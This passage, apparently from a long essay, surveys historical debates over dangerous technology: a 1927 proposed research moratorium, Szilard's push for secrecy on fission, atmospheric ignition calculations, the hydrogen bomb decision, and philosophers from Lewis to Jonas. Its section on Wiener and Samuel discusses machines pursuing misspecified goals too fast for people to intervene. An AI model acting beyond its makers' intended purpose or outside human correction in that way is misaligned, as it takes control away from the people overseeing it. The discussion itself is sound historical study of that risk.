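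Russell imagined a secret society of physiologists who would kidnap every head of government on the same day and inject them with something to make them benevolent. But he thought the physiologists would have to inject themselves first. Otherwise, they would prefer to earn titles and fortunes by injecting army recruits to make them ferocious.

Haldane and Russell both thought war was the main danger, and neither proposed to stop research. Both wanted a world government, which Russell thought someone would have to impose by force. Haldane thought fear would teach people to behave better as they became able to do more damage, while Russell thought they would just pursue the same aims more effectively. The League of Nations failed and a worse war followed, which favours Russell's view. But no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and fear is probably part of the reason.

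### A ten-year holiday from research

On Sunday 4 September 1927 Arthur Burroughs, the Bishop of Ripon, preached in Leeds to members of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, who were there for its annual meeting. *The British Association for the Advancement of Science and Public Attitudes* (Collins, 1978) describes the sermon and the reaction to it. Without calling science wicked, the bishop argued that it was changing society faster than people could change themselves, and that the gap could be closed by speeding up moral progress or slowing down science. He suggested, "at the risk of being lynched", that people outside science might be no less happy if every physical and chemical laboratory closed for ten years and the researchers worked on how to get along together instead.

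According to a newspaper report, *Bishop's Hint to Scientists* (1927), the bishop thought people could live quite happily if aviation, wireless and television advanced no further. The Spectator's *The British Association* (1927) adds that he exempted physiological research. His proposed moratorium therefore covered physics and chemistry but spared at least part of medicine, which made it much narrower than a holiday from science. He later wrote in a private letter that he had made the remark "with a broad smile".

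Few people took the sermon in good humour. Sir Arthur Keith, who had opened the meeting with a lecture defending Darwin, thought the bishop was attacking his lecture. Sun (Auckland)'s *No Rest* (1927) quotes his reply that the Church did not realise that "we cannot rest". The Spectator pointed out that the bishop had not mentioned Darwinism. According to Time's *At Leeds*, the physicist Sir Oliver Lodge said that the bishop reminded him of his grandmother, who was alarmed by trains that went 40 miles an hour. Lodge's good joke makes a poor argument, because one false alarm about trains is little evidence about poison gas. The Spectator thought the bishop's idea impractical but highly respectable.

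Better answers came over the next three years. Collins found that defending science became almost obligatory for the Association's president in his annual address. In 1929 the geologist Thomas Holland argued that only the United States and the British Empire had enough minerals to fight a long modern war, so controlling minerals could help keep the peace. In 1930 the botanist F. O. Bower recalled that the chemist William Crookes had predicted in 1898 that the world would run short of wheat, and that artificial fertiliser and new strains of wheat had prevented the shortage. This is probably the best reply the bishop received, because many people would have gone hungry if chemists and plant breeders had taken their holiday in 1900.

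The American physicist Robert Millikan, to whom the bishop wrote his letter, disputed the charge that scientists were making war worse. According to another newspaper report, *Science Will Save Mankind* (1930), he said in a speech that every advance has ten peaceful uses for each destructive one, and that explosives and fertilisers are basically the same thing. But counting uses does little to answer the charge, because one destructive use can outweigh ten peaceful ones.

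Millikan also addressed the fear that scientists would release the energy inside the atom before people were fit to have it. In *Alleged Sins of Science*, Millikan (1930) quotes the chemist Frederick Soddy's hope that nobody would make this discovery until it was clear what was involved. Millikan thought it highly improbable that there was any appreciable energy to release. He said people could sleep in peace because the Creator had put "some fool-proof elements into His handiwork". Haldane, too, had doubted that induced radioactivity would ever be profitable. Nielsen recalls that even in 1945, when the bomb was nearly ready, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, was sure that it would never go off.

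The bishop had no way to make every country take his holiday. If they all had, James Chadwick would not have discovered the neutron in 1932, and physicists might not have split uranium until after the Second World War. But Britain would have had no radar in 1940 if it had taken the holiday alone.

### Szilard tries to keep a secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was one of the few people who took atomic weapons seriously this early. He had read *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells's novel about a war with atomic bombs. In 1933, as a refugee in London, he realised that if a nucleus released two neutrons whenever one neutron struck it, each reaction could set off two more. After about eighty doublings, which would take around a millionth of a second, the reaction would have used up a kilogram of uranium. Szilard patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to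 keep it secret.

Leo Szilard did not know which element could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons could split uranium, and they published the result in January. A chain reaction in uranium would be possible only if it released spare neutrons when it split. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who headed the leading French group, and suggested that physicists might have to keep the answer to themselves. In March Szilard and Walter Zinn found the neutrons at Columbia University in New York, and so did Enrico Fermi's team in the same building. Fermi disliked secrecy and thought a bomb was a remote possibility, but he gave in. Both teams sent their papers to a journal and asked the editor to delay printing them.

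Joliot's group had already announced on 18 March that uranium released neutrons. It turned down Szilard's proposal and on 22 April published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons for each nucleus that split. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number would be enough for a chain reaction. Within days, scientists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to the German government about the possible uses of uranium.

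The plan needed every laboratory to agree. Joliot had reason to doubt that they would, since another American group had already published related work, and a scientist who kept quiet could lose credit to a rival. The experiment was also easy enough that three teams got the same result within weeks of each other, using equipment that many laboratories had. Above all, there was no war yet, most physicists did not believe a bomb could be built, and nobody had authority over journals across several countries.

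By the summer of 1940 this had changed. Germany had occupied France, and the Americans set up a committee that asked authors to hold back papers on uranium. Most agreed. Szilard had already persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably impure and got a discouraging result, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much difference this made. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from the American journals. He guessed why and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project.

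Katja Grace studied Szilard's campaign and concluded that it had limited or ambiguous success, although it probably helped prepare the way for later censorship. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of studies that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history, cites this conclusion alongside Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies got past even the wartime bomb project's security. Secrecy seems to have gained some time, but only after governments took charge of it.

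Szilard thought a German bomb would be worse than an American one, so in August 1939, instead of trying to prevent the bomb, he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. In July 1945, with Germany defeated, he organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering it terms and a chance to surrender.

### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

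In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how to design an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If this released enough heat to make the neighbouring nitrogen fuse as well, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, soon decided that this could not happen.

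The question comes down to a comparison. Hot air gains energy when nuclei fuse, and it loses energy because fast electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and the radiation escapes. In each cubic metre, the gain per second is

*G* = ½ *n*² ⟨*σv*⟩ *Q*

Here *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in the cubic metre, ⟨*σv*⟩ is a measure of how readily they react at a given temperature, and *Q* is the energy from one reaction, about 17 million electronvolts. The loss, for electrons moving well below the speed of light, is roughly

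*L* = *C* *n*² *Z*³ √*T*

where *C* is a constant, *T* is the temperature and *Z* is the electric charge of the nucleus. The fire can sustain itself only if *G* is greater than *L*. Both contain *n*², so thicker air would not tip the balance.

Nitrogen is a very bad fuel by this measure. Its *Z* is 7, so it loses 7³, or 343, times as much energy this way as the same number of hydrogen nuclei at the same temperature. Two nitrogen nuclei also repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei at the same distance, so they are much harder to fuse.

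Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the full calculation in Los Alamos report LA-602 in August 1946, a year after the first atomic test, code-named Trinity, in New Mexico in July 1945. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) mistakenly places the report six months before the test. The people who went ahead with Trinity relied on earlier, less formal versions of the work. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so Konopinski and his colleagues chose assumptions that made ignition look as likely as possible. Even so, they found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature.

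They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It fell as the temperature rose, and just above 10 million electronvolts it was only about 1.6, which they found disquieting. But that temperature is more than 100 billion degrees, at least a thousand times hotter than the inside of an atomic bomb. They estimated that reaching it would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, the size of a ball over twelve metres across. Even then, the electrons would lose further energy in collisions with light, a loss that the 1.6 did not include.

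They ended by calling further work highly desirable, because some other, less simple kind of burning might still be possible, and their argument was complex and had no satisfactory basis in experiment. Bethe was less cautious. In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, he said Konopinski had shown that it was "incredibly impossible" to set the atmosphere on fire.

Arthur Compton, who supervised part of the project, told the novelist Pearl Buck about the decision. In a well-known 1959 account, she wrote that he would have stopped work if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe denied that anyone had ever calculated such a probability, and he is probably right, because LA-602 contains a ratio of energies, not a probability. Compton's memoir gives no number either. He recalled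 agreeing with Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Berkeley group, that they must not build the bomb without a firm assurance that it could not explode the air or the sea. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's view that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

A limit of three in a million on the chance of killing everyone is strict if only people alive at the time are counted. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so the limit comes to an expected 6,900 deaths, far fewer than the firebombing of Tokyo caused on a single night that March. But this figure leaves out all the people who would have been born later if humanity had survived.

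Any very small estimate of risk must also allow for the chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the physicists made a serious mistake, and one chance in 100 that the air would ignite if they did. The risk is then one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's supposed limit, however small a risk they had calculated. Physicists at Los Alamos did make a serious mistake in 1954. They expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. Fallout from the test sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Toby Ord compares the Castle Bravo calculation with the earlier one about igniting the air in *The Precipice* (2020).

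The comparison is a little unfair to the wartime physicists. The safety factor of 1.6 applied to a hypothetical bomb. At the temperature of the real one, the margin was far greater, so an error by a factor of two or three would not have changed the conclusion. The physicists had good reason to go ahead, but secrecy prevented anyone who did not already want the bomb from checking their work. They also could not start with a small trial, because the first test was the first real exposure to the risk. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, watched Trinity from about ten miles away. The flash lasted longer than he expected, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

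### The argument over the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected. It had already rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Teller and several others now wanted an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic explosion sets off fusion in hydrogen. An atomic bomb is limited in size because too much uranium or plutonium in one place starts to react early. Hydrogen does not have this problem, so the only limit on the new bomb's size would be the means of carrying it.

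The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers for advice. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October, with Oppenheimer as chair. They thought the bomb had a better than even chance of working within five years, but all eight opposed the all-out effort. They objected partly on practical grounds, because the design of the day needed tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and reactors could make it only by making less plutonium for atomic bombs.

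The members disagreed about whether relinquishing the hydrogen bomb should depend on what other countries did. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the United States should never build it. They argued that its power had no limit, so its main use would be to kill civilians in enormous numbers. By refusing, they thought, the country could set an example and put some limit on the totality of war. If the Soviets built one anyway and used it, the Americans could strike back just as effectively with their stock of atomic bombs.

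Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wrote a separate opinion. They called the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because any country that developed the bomb would have to test it, and others would probably detect the test. An American aircraft had just detected the Soviet test by collecting radioactive dust over the Pacific.

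Teller and his allies argued that the Soviets would build a hydrogen bomb whatever the Americans did, and that if only one country had the bomb, it could dictate terms to the rest. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. That argument was hard to answer after the bombing of Tokyo and Dresden. Teller also argued that scientists should find out what is possible and leave the country to decide whether to build it. His argument was less persuasive because he was lobbying hard for the bomb himself.

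The Atomic Energy Commission voted three to two against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, but the decision was President Truman's. On 31 January 1950 he met three advisers for about seven minutes and asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. They said yes, and he said that in that case there was no choice. He did not ask what would happen if the Russians built it and the Americans had waited, which was the question that divided the scientists.

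| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | July 1945 | August 1949 |
| Early theoretical work on a hydrogen bomb | 1942 | 1946 |
| First test of a full two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1952, about 10 million tons of TNT | November 1955, about 1.6 million tons |

The Soviet record supports Teller on one important point. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb for years before Truman made his decision, and in August 1953 they tested an intermediate design with a force of about 400,000 tons of TNT. Andrei Sakharov, who did much to invent it, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of stupidity, and would have continued regardless. The example that Oppenheimer's group hoped to set therefore seems unlikely to have worked.

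Their argument about retaliation holds up better. Herbert York, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, concluded in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited until the Soviet test of 1953 to start, and still had its own large hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviets or soon afterwards. In the meantime it had many more atomic bombs than the Soviets, and by 1952 it had tested one with a force of 500,000 tons of TNT. If York is right, trying the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed would have carried very little risk. The Soviets might well have refused it or cheated, but the Americans would have found out in time to respond. Nobody could be sure of this in 1950, though, and a president who waited and guessed wrong would have borne a heavy responsibility.

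In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design for the hydrogen bomb, and most of its opponents on the committee dropped their objections. Oppenheimer explained at a hearing in 1954 that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. This suggests that his moral objection in 1949 had depended on the bomb being hard to build.

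### Von Neumann's lions and lambs

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who had helped to design the atomic and hydrogen bombs and had favoured building the latter, published "Can We Survive Technology?" in *Fortune* magazine in 1955. He thought that earlier societies had coped with more powerful technology by expanding into new land and markets, but that this was coming to an end because technology's effects now extended across the whole earth. His examples included nuclear weapons and deliberate control of the climate, and he mentioned that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit.

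Von Neumann denied that anyone could keep the useful technologies and ban only the harmful ones. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, he argues that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together everywhere that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought that the more useful a technique is, the more disruptive it can be. Forecasting the weather well, for example, requires understanding what drives it, and someone who understands that may be able to change it. As evidence, he pointed to officials' hard work to separate secret military science from open science, a separation that never lasted more than about five years.

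Von Neumann's argument holds better for knowledge than for equipment. The same physics explains a nuclear power station and a bomb, and the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for either. But most power stations use uranium enriched to about 5 percent, bombs generally use about 90 percent, and an inspector can measure the difference. Nielsen accepts most of the argument but adds that the danger of a discovery depends partly on what people have already built. A long-range missile is less dangerous if a working missile shield exists.

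Von Neumann offered no general solution. He wrote that "for progress there is no cure" and recommended patience, flexibility, intelligence and a long series of small, correct decisions. This advice is sensible as long as people have time to notice that a decision was wrong.

### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought machines would take that time away. He had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the war, and in 1947 he publicly refused to send one of his papers to an engineer developing guided missiles. In May 1960 he published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in the journal *Science*.

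Wiener disputed the comforting belief that a machine can do only what its maker put into it, and so can never get out of hand. He cited a checkers (draughts) program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, which improved with practice and could beat Samuel after some hours of play. Wiener concluded that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limits. They also act much faster than people. If a machine acts so fast, and so irrevocably, that nobody can step in before it has finished, he wrote, then we had better be sure that its purpose is what we really want, and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

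He illustrated this with a story by W. W. Jacobs, in which a couple wish on a magic monkey's paw for £200. Their wish comes true when a man from a factory tells them that its machinery has killed their son and that the company will pay them £200. Wiener thought that, in the same way, a military computer trained on war games and told only to win might do so with losses that no general would accept. He also compared intelligent machines to educated slaves in the ancient world, whose owners wanted them to be both clever and obedient. He thought the owners could not fully have both.

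Samuel answered in the same journal that September, under the same title with the words "A Refutation" added. He agreed that machines can outdo their designers and be dangerous, but only in the way that a car can outrun its designer and sometimes kill people. He insisted that nothing comes out of a computer that someone has not put in, and that his own program learned by rules he had written. This is true but less reassuring than he made it sound, because he wrote all the rules and still could not predict the program's moves well enough to avoid losing to it.

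He granted that people should give a machine the right purpose, but he thought this was easy. Someone who wants the house at 70 degrees in the morning should set the thermostat to 70 and not to 32, and can then sleep without worrying that the furnace will heat the house to some other temperature. But a thermostat needs only one number, and its owner can get up and change it. Wiener worried about purposes that nobody knows how to state completely, such as winning a war with acceptable losses, and about machines that finish acting before anyone can intervene.

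Samuel's objection to the comparison with slaves is much stronger. A slave has a will of his own and reasons to resent his master, and cleverness helps him act on them. Making a machine cleverer does not by itself give it a will or any resentment. Samuel allowed that a machine might one day rewrite its own rules or design a better machine, but only on instructions that originally came from a person. He thought that anyone who believed a machine could form a will of its own would have to believe in magic, or else believe that people have no will either. Wiener could have dropped the comparison with slaves without weakening his argument much, because the monkey's paw has no will and simply does what the couple ask.

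Near the end Samuel mentioned a possible exception. Some researchers hoped to connect large numbers of simple devices, a little like nerve cells, and to train the resulting "neural net" instead of programming it step by step. The leading AI models of 2026 are neural nets. Samuel thought nobody would know what all the connections in such a net did, so its behaviour would be unpredictable and might be dangerous. He was not alarmed, since the largest net anyone could build in 1960 was closer to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain. If such nets ever became practical, he wrote, people would have to look at them much more closely than he or Wiener had done.

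## Critics of the mastery of nature, from Lewis to Jonas

Wiener and Samuel disagreed about whether people could keep control of clever machines. Other critics thought that technology was dangerous even when people fully controlled it, because whoever controlled it would gain power over everyone else. C. S. Lewis, an Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, argued this in lectures for the University of Durham in February 1943. He described a man dying of tuberculosis who had said that humanity had nature "whacked" and who counted himself as a casualty on the winning side. Lewis did not want to belittle the benefits of science, but he asked who was winning.

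### Lewis's Conditioners

In *The Abolition of Man*, Lewis (1944) begins with the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. He argues that someone who buys an air ticket has no power over nature himself, just as a man who pays a porter to carry him is not himself strong. Other people can refuse to sell him the ticket, and in wartime they can bomb him from the air. Contraception gives living people power over future ones by letting them decide who will be born. Lewis concludes that man's power over nature is really the power of some people over others "with Nature as its instrument".

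He is not complaining that wicked people misuse inventions. Public ownership would change the picture, he says, but governments would still have power over their subjects, and earlier generations over later ones. The rest of his argument depends on this power over later generations:

1. Each generation changes the world it hands on, which limits what its successors can do.
2. Some generation will eventually learn to make its descendants whatever it likes, through selective breeding and an education based on a perfected psychology.
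3. Everyone born afterwards will live as that generation chose. Within it, a few hundred planners, whom Lewis calls the Conditioners, will decide for billions of people.
4. The Conditioners will decide what everyone else believes is right, so no belief about what is right can guide them. They will follow whichever impulse is strongest, and impulses come from such things as heredity and digestion. Nature will therefore rule the Conditioners, and through them everyone else.

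Lewis argues that power does not simply grow from one generation to the next. He imagines that the most powerful generation might live in some future century. The last people on earth would be the weakest of all, because earlier generations would have shaped them and they would have few descendants to shape.

The perfected psychology is the most doubtful part of Lewis's argument. Lewis himself says that the obstinacy of real mothers, nurses and children has kept educators from achieving more than a little of what they planned. The Soviet Union controlled its schools and newspapers for seventy years and still failed to produce the new kind of person it wanted. A technique that worked directly on genes or the brain might do better, but later generations could use it to reverse the changes, unless the Conditioners also made them unwilling to.

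It is also unclear why the Conditioners would lose their values. People who learn that evolution explains why they love their children do not stop loving them. Lewis anticipated this reply. He argued that the Conditioners would know how to remove such feelings as well as produce them, so they would have to decide which to keep, and having a feeling does not justify keeping it. Yet he accepts elsewhere that people can criticise one moral rule by appealing to a more basic one, much as a great poet changes a language from within. The Conditioners could do the same. Lewis would say that they would then still be subject to morality and would not have conquered human nature. That seems right, but it means only rulers who reject every value would be ruled by their impulses, and a new technique does not force anyone to reject every value.

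Lewis's argument about power applies even if the Conditioners are kind. They would still be masters in Maheshwari and Nyholm's sense, because the people they shaped could neither refuse nor hold them to account.

Lewis expected the objection that people had issued such warnings at every step and had always been wrong. He answered with a joke about an Irishman who finds that a new stove halves his fuel bill and concludes that two will heat his house for nothing. Lewis thought that people could gain by treating one thing after another as raw material, until they treated themselves that way. Then the people who were supposed to gain would be the ones harmed. The joke is a fair answer to anyone who relies only on science's good record, though it gives no reason to think that the next step is the fatal one.

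### Horkheimer and Adorno's route

Two German exiles in the United States, Max Horkheimer and the philosopher Theodor Adorno, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. Horkheimer directed the Institute of Social Research, a group of mostly Marxist scholars whose Frankfurt headquarters the Nazi police had closed in 1933. He and Adorno wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* during the war to explain why reason and science had not prevented barbarism. In a 1944 prospectus quoted in *Redeeming Reason* (1998), they looked for the causes in "the processes through which mankind established its rule over nature".

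Horkheimer and Adorno start from what people must do to themselves to control anything, rather than from who owns the aeroplane, as Lewis does. Their best-known example is Homer's Odysseus, the Ulysses of Dante's poem, sailing past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his rowers' ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, so that they have to keep rowing and he can hear the song but cannot move. The ship escapes only because he commands other people and suppresses his own desires.

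Horkheimer made a more theoretical version of the argument in *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), which *The Cunning of Unreason and Nature's Revolt* (Denham, 1997) discusses alongside his earlier work. He argued that people once used reason to judge whether an aim was good, but now used it mainly to work out how to achieve whatever aim they had. A company that sees a forest only as timber can easily come to see its workers only as hours of labour. He also thought that people had to suppress their own nature to take part in this, and that they might respond with rebellion, crime or mental breakdown, or simply submit.

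In 1937 Horkheimer still favoured mastering nature, and complained that rival interests were preventing society from using its full powers to do so. By 1940 he was writing that reason entitles people to understand nature but not to dominate it. In the meantime he had watched the rise of Hitler and Stalin, and his colleague Walter Benjamin had killed himself while fleeing the Nazis. Denham thinks Horkheimer changed his mind less than it appears. He still accepted that people have to struggle with nature to live, but he objected to large-scale destruction for no worthwhile purpose.

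Critics often accuse Horkheimer and Adorno of leaving out history, because the two find the same fault in Homer's sailors as in modern industry. Ancient sailors had little control over nature, and ancient societies had many slaves, so domination does not require advanced technology. If planning ahead and resisting temptation are enough to produce domination, it is hard to see any remedy. Horkheimer said privately in 1946 that he and Adorno wanted to rescue the Enlightenment, but, as Omodeo complains, they left open how science could be emancipated.

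They also said little about what science had achieved. Before modern medicine, nearly half of all children died before they grew up, and today about 4 in 100 die before the age of five. Lewis claimed that every new power over nature is also a power over people. Among the inventions responsible for this progress, his claim fits piped water, which a company can cut off, better than vaccination, which nobody can undo once a child has had it. Officials still decide which children get the vaccine, and may decide unfairly, but they have far less power over those children than the disease had, and the unfairness is a reason to share vaccines more fairly.

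### Leiss asks who dominates whom

William Leiss, a student of former Institute member Herbert Marcuse, took up the question of fair shares in *The Domination of Nature* (1972). According to Cupani's *Ciência e domínio da natureza* (2021), Leiss's central claim is that the phrase "domination of nature" only seems to have an obvious meaning. His main objection is that humanity does not act as one person. He argues that, in everyday life, controlling nature has generally meant that some person or group controls a region's resources and wholly or partly excludes everyone else. When a government dams a river, for example, the government rather than humanity as a whole decides which farmers get the water and whose villages are flooded.

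Talk of "man" mastering nature makes it hard to see that some people dominate others. In a preface quoted in Dumain's *William Fleiss, The Domination of Nature (1)* (2009), Leiss writes that one of the main functions of the idea of mastering nature was to keep people from noticing new forms of domination among themselves. He also thinks success in physics misled people about politics. A physicist can reduce falling bodies to a few equations because she ignores nearly everything else about them. A government that applies her results has to deal with rival groups, which the equations leave out.

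Unlike the later Horkheimer, Leiss thought mastery could be good, but only if people controlled their own destructive desires and decided together, freely, what they needed. Lewis doubted that any arrangement could remove the power of some people over others. Leiss thought a free society could, though he was vague about how. Hellner (2007), in *William Leiss, Hera, and the Fate of Science*, objects that Leiss had earlier treated bureaucracies as the problem, but in a later book placed his slim hopes in Canadian ones, such as a board that reviewed the herbicide alachlor. This may be less of a retreat than it sounds. If domination means that a few people decide and shut out the rest, a regulator that has to hear objections is one of the few practical remedies, although it cannot hear objections from people who have not been born.

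### Jonas and the limits of older ethics

The philosopher Hans Jonas made future people his main concern. He left Germany in 1933, fought the Nazis in the British army and later taught in New York. He had studied under Martin Heidegger, who thought modern technology leads people to see nature, and eventually each other, as stock to be used. Berdinesen (2023), in an essay with the same title as Jonas's book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, hears an echo of this view in Jonas's claim that technology's promises have turned into a threat.

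*Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972) starts with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* in praise of human cleverness. In the chorus, people plough the earth and net the fish, but the earth never tires and the sea never runs out. Jonas thinks that moral philosophers took this for granted until modern times. They assumed that human nature was fixed, that new cities would replace any that fell, that dealings with the non-human world raised no moral questions, and that an action had its important effects soon and nearby. "Love thy neighbour", for example, concerns someone alive now. A person who acted carefully and meant well was not blamed for what followed centuries later.

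Jonas argues that none of these assumptions is still safe. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet and accumulate, so each generation faces conditions for which experience has not prepared it, and some of the damage is irreversible. People can also do much more than they can predict. He concludes that ignorance of the long-term consequences is itself a reason for restraint.

Jonas's history is slightly oversimplified. Plato described how the hills around Athens had lost their trees and soil, and Lewis's collection of traditional moral sayings has a section on duties to posterity. But the damage the Athenians could do was limited to their own hills, unlike the damage from a nuclear war, which could affect everyone.

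Jonas therefore proposes a new imperative, that people should act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He compares it with Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, under which people should act only on rules they could will everyone to follow. A lying promise fails Kant's test, because if everybody made such promises nobody would believe them. But the test does not rule out wanting the present generation to live well and humanity to end afterwards, because that wish involves no contradiction, so Jonas needs another argument. He also addresses his rule to governments, since one person's private choices rarely affect the survival of the species.

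Jonas made the argument in his main book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He bases his ethics on metaphysics, not religion. He holds that living things have purposes, that a world with purposes is better than one without any, and that human beings, who alone can take responsibility, must make sure that there is always someone who can. His example is a newborn baby, whose helplessness alone obliges adults to care for it. A critic can accept this duty to a baby who exists and still deny any duty to ensure that there will be babies in the future. Many people do want humanity to survive, for the sake of their grandchildren or of what later people might achieve. These are good reasons to give survival great weight, but Jonas wanted an absolute ban on risking it.

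Jonas's call to preserve "genuine" human life raises another problem. He did not want humanity to survive as contented, drugged subjects, a fear close to Lewis's. He also worried that a cure for ageing would leave a world with few children and little curiosity, though he admitted his bias and gave no verdict. If a government blocked such a cure to keep life genuine, many people who wanted to live would die.

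### The heuristics of fear

Jonas thought that people often discover what they value only when they might lose it, as a sick person discovers the value of health. He called using fear in this way the "heuristics of fear". In his view, decision-makers must first imagine the distant harm a technology might do, and then let the thought affect them. In 1972 he had doubted that this could work, because he thought fear could deal with dangers close enough to hit us but only awe of the sacred could deal with distant ones. By 1979 he had decided that people ought to learn to fear on behalf of others. In *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, Ferguson (2025) argues that this "ought" means more than that such fear would be fitting or useful.

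Jonas also argued that when the stakes are this high and forecasts conflict, decisions should give more weight to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss. He gave three reasons. Evolution works in small steps and can tolerate many mistakes, while technology takes large steps quickly. People are freest at the beginning of a development, before they depend on it, as Butler had noticed with machines. Finally, extinction would be worse than missing out on a promised paradise, because humanity can live without the paradise.

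Behind this rule is an argument about gambling with what belongs to other people:

1. Nearly everything we do puts other people's interests at some risk, so morality cannot forbid all such risks.
2. Nobody may stake everything that other people have just to make life better. A leader may risk a nation's existence to save it from a terrible evil, but not to improve it.
3. The existence of humanity includes everything that future people could ever have. They cannot consent to the bet, and the people alive now have no right to choose extinction for the species, even unanimously.
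4. Some modern technologies may put humanity's existence, or its capacity for responsibility, at stake, and nobody can calculate the odds reliably.
5. Governments must therefore never take such a gamble, and must treat a serious possibility of losing it as if it were a certainty.

In the hypothetical drug case, the break-even chance of harm was 10 percent, and a more useful drug would justify a higher limit. For a technology that might end humanity, Jonas in effect sets the limit at zero, whatever the benefits. The physicists who calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the air could not have met that standard, because they could not rule out a mistake. Jonas could reply that he meant only serious possibilities, but that requires a threshold for how probable a disaster must be to count as serious, and he gives none.

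Fear is also a poor guide when both choices are frightening. In 1939 Szilard urged the United States toward the bomb because he feared a German one. A country that gives up a line of medical research may later be helpless in an epidemic. Jonas partly answers this objection by allowing a desperate gamble to prevent a great evil, so he can accept a risky vaccine in a deadly epidemic while rejecting a risky attempt to perfect the species. But if humanity could perish either way, his rule doesn't settle the choice, and governments have to compare the probabilities after all. His argument is strongest against projects that promise only improvement when waiting is safe.

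Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas's defence of people who raise alarms: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". Jonas thought it unjust to mock them afterwards because things had turned out well. His defence is fair if people acted on the warning, but it could excuse any false alarm. Evidence of the original danger can distinguish the two cases. If engineers repair a dam after a warning and the dam holds, an inspector can still examine the cracks they filled.

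### Who would speak for the future

Jonas saw that elected governments answer to living voters. "The non-existent has no lobby," he said in his 1972 lecture. In the later book he asked which political system could make people accept sacrifices for the distant future. He granted that a well-meaning and well-informed tyranny would have some advantages over democracy, because it could impose unpopular measures. He even considered whether rulers might have to deceive the public for its own good, as Plato had suggested with his "noble lie". He was less impressed by actual communist governments, which he thought shared the faith in endless technical progress.

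Tyrants are unlikely to stay well informed, because people are afraid to bring them bad news. Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea until the sea lost most of its water, and Soviet officials at first concealed the Chernobyl accident. Jonas's proposal also conflicts with his own imperative. Rulers who manage everyone's beliefs for the sake of future generations closely resemble Lewis's Conditioners, and people who live under a permanent lie can hardly take responsibility for the future.

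Defenders of Jonas reply that he was applying the heuristics of fear to politics. On their reading, he described tyranny to frighten people into restraining themselves while they still could. This is plausible, since Jonas had fled a dictatorship and fought it, but it doesn't settle what he would have recommended if nobody had listened.

Wales represents people not yet born in a milder way. Since 2016 it has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review how public bodies take account of the long term and publish recommendations, but cannot overrule those bodies. Jonas might well have thought this too weak for the dangers he had in mind.

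## The precautionary principle, its critics and its repairs

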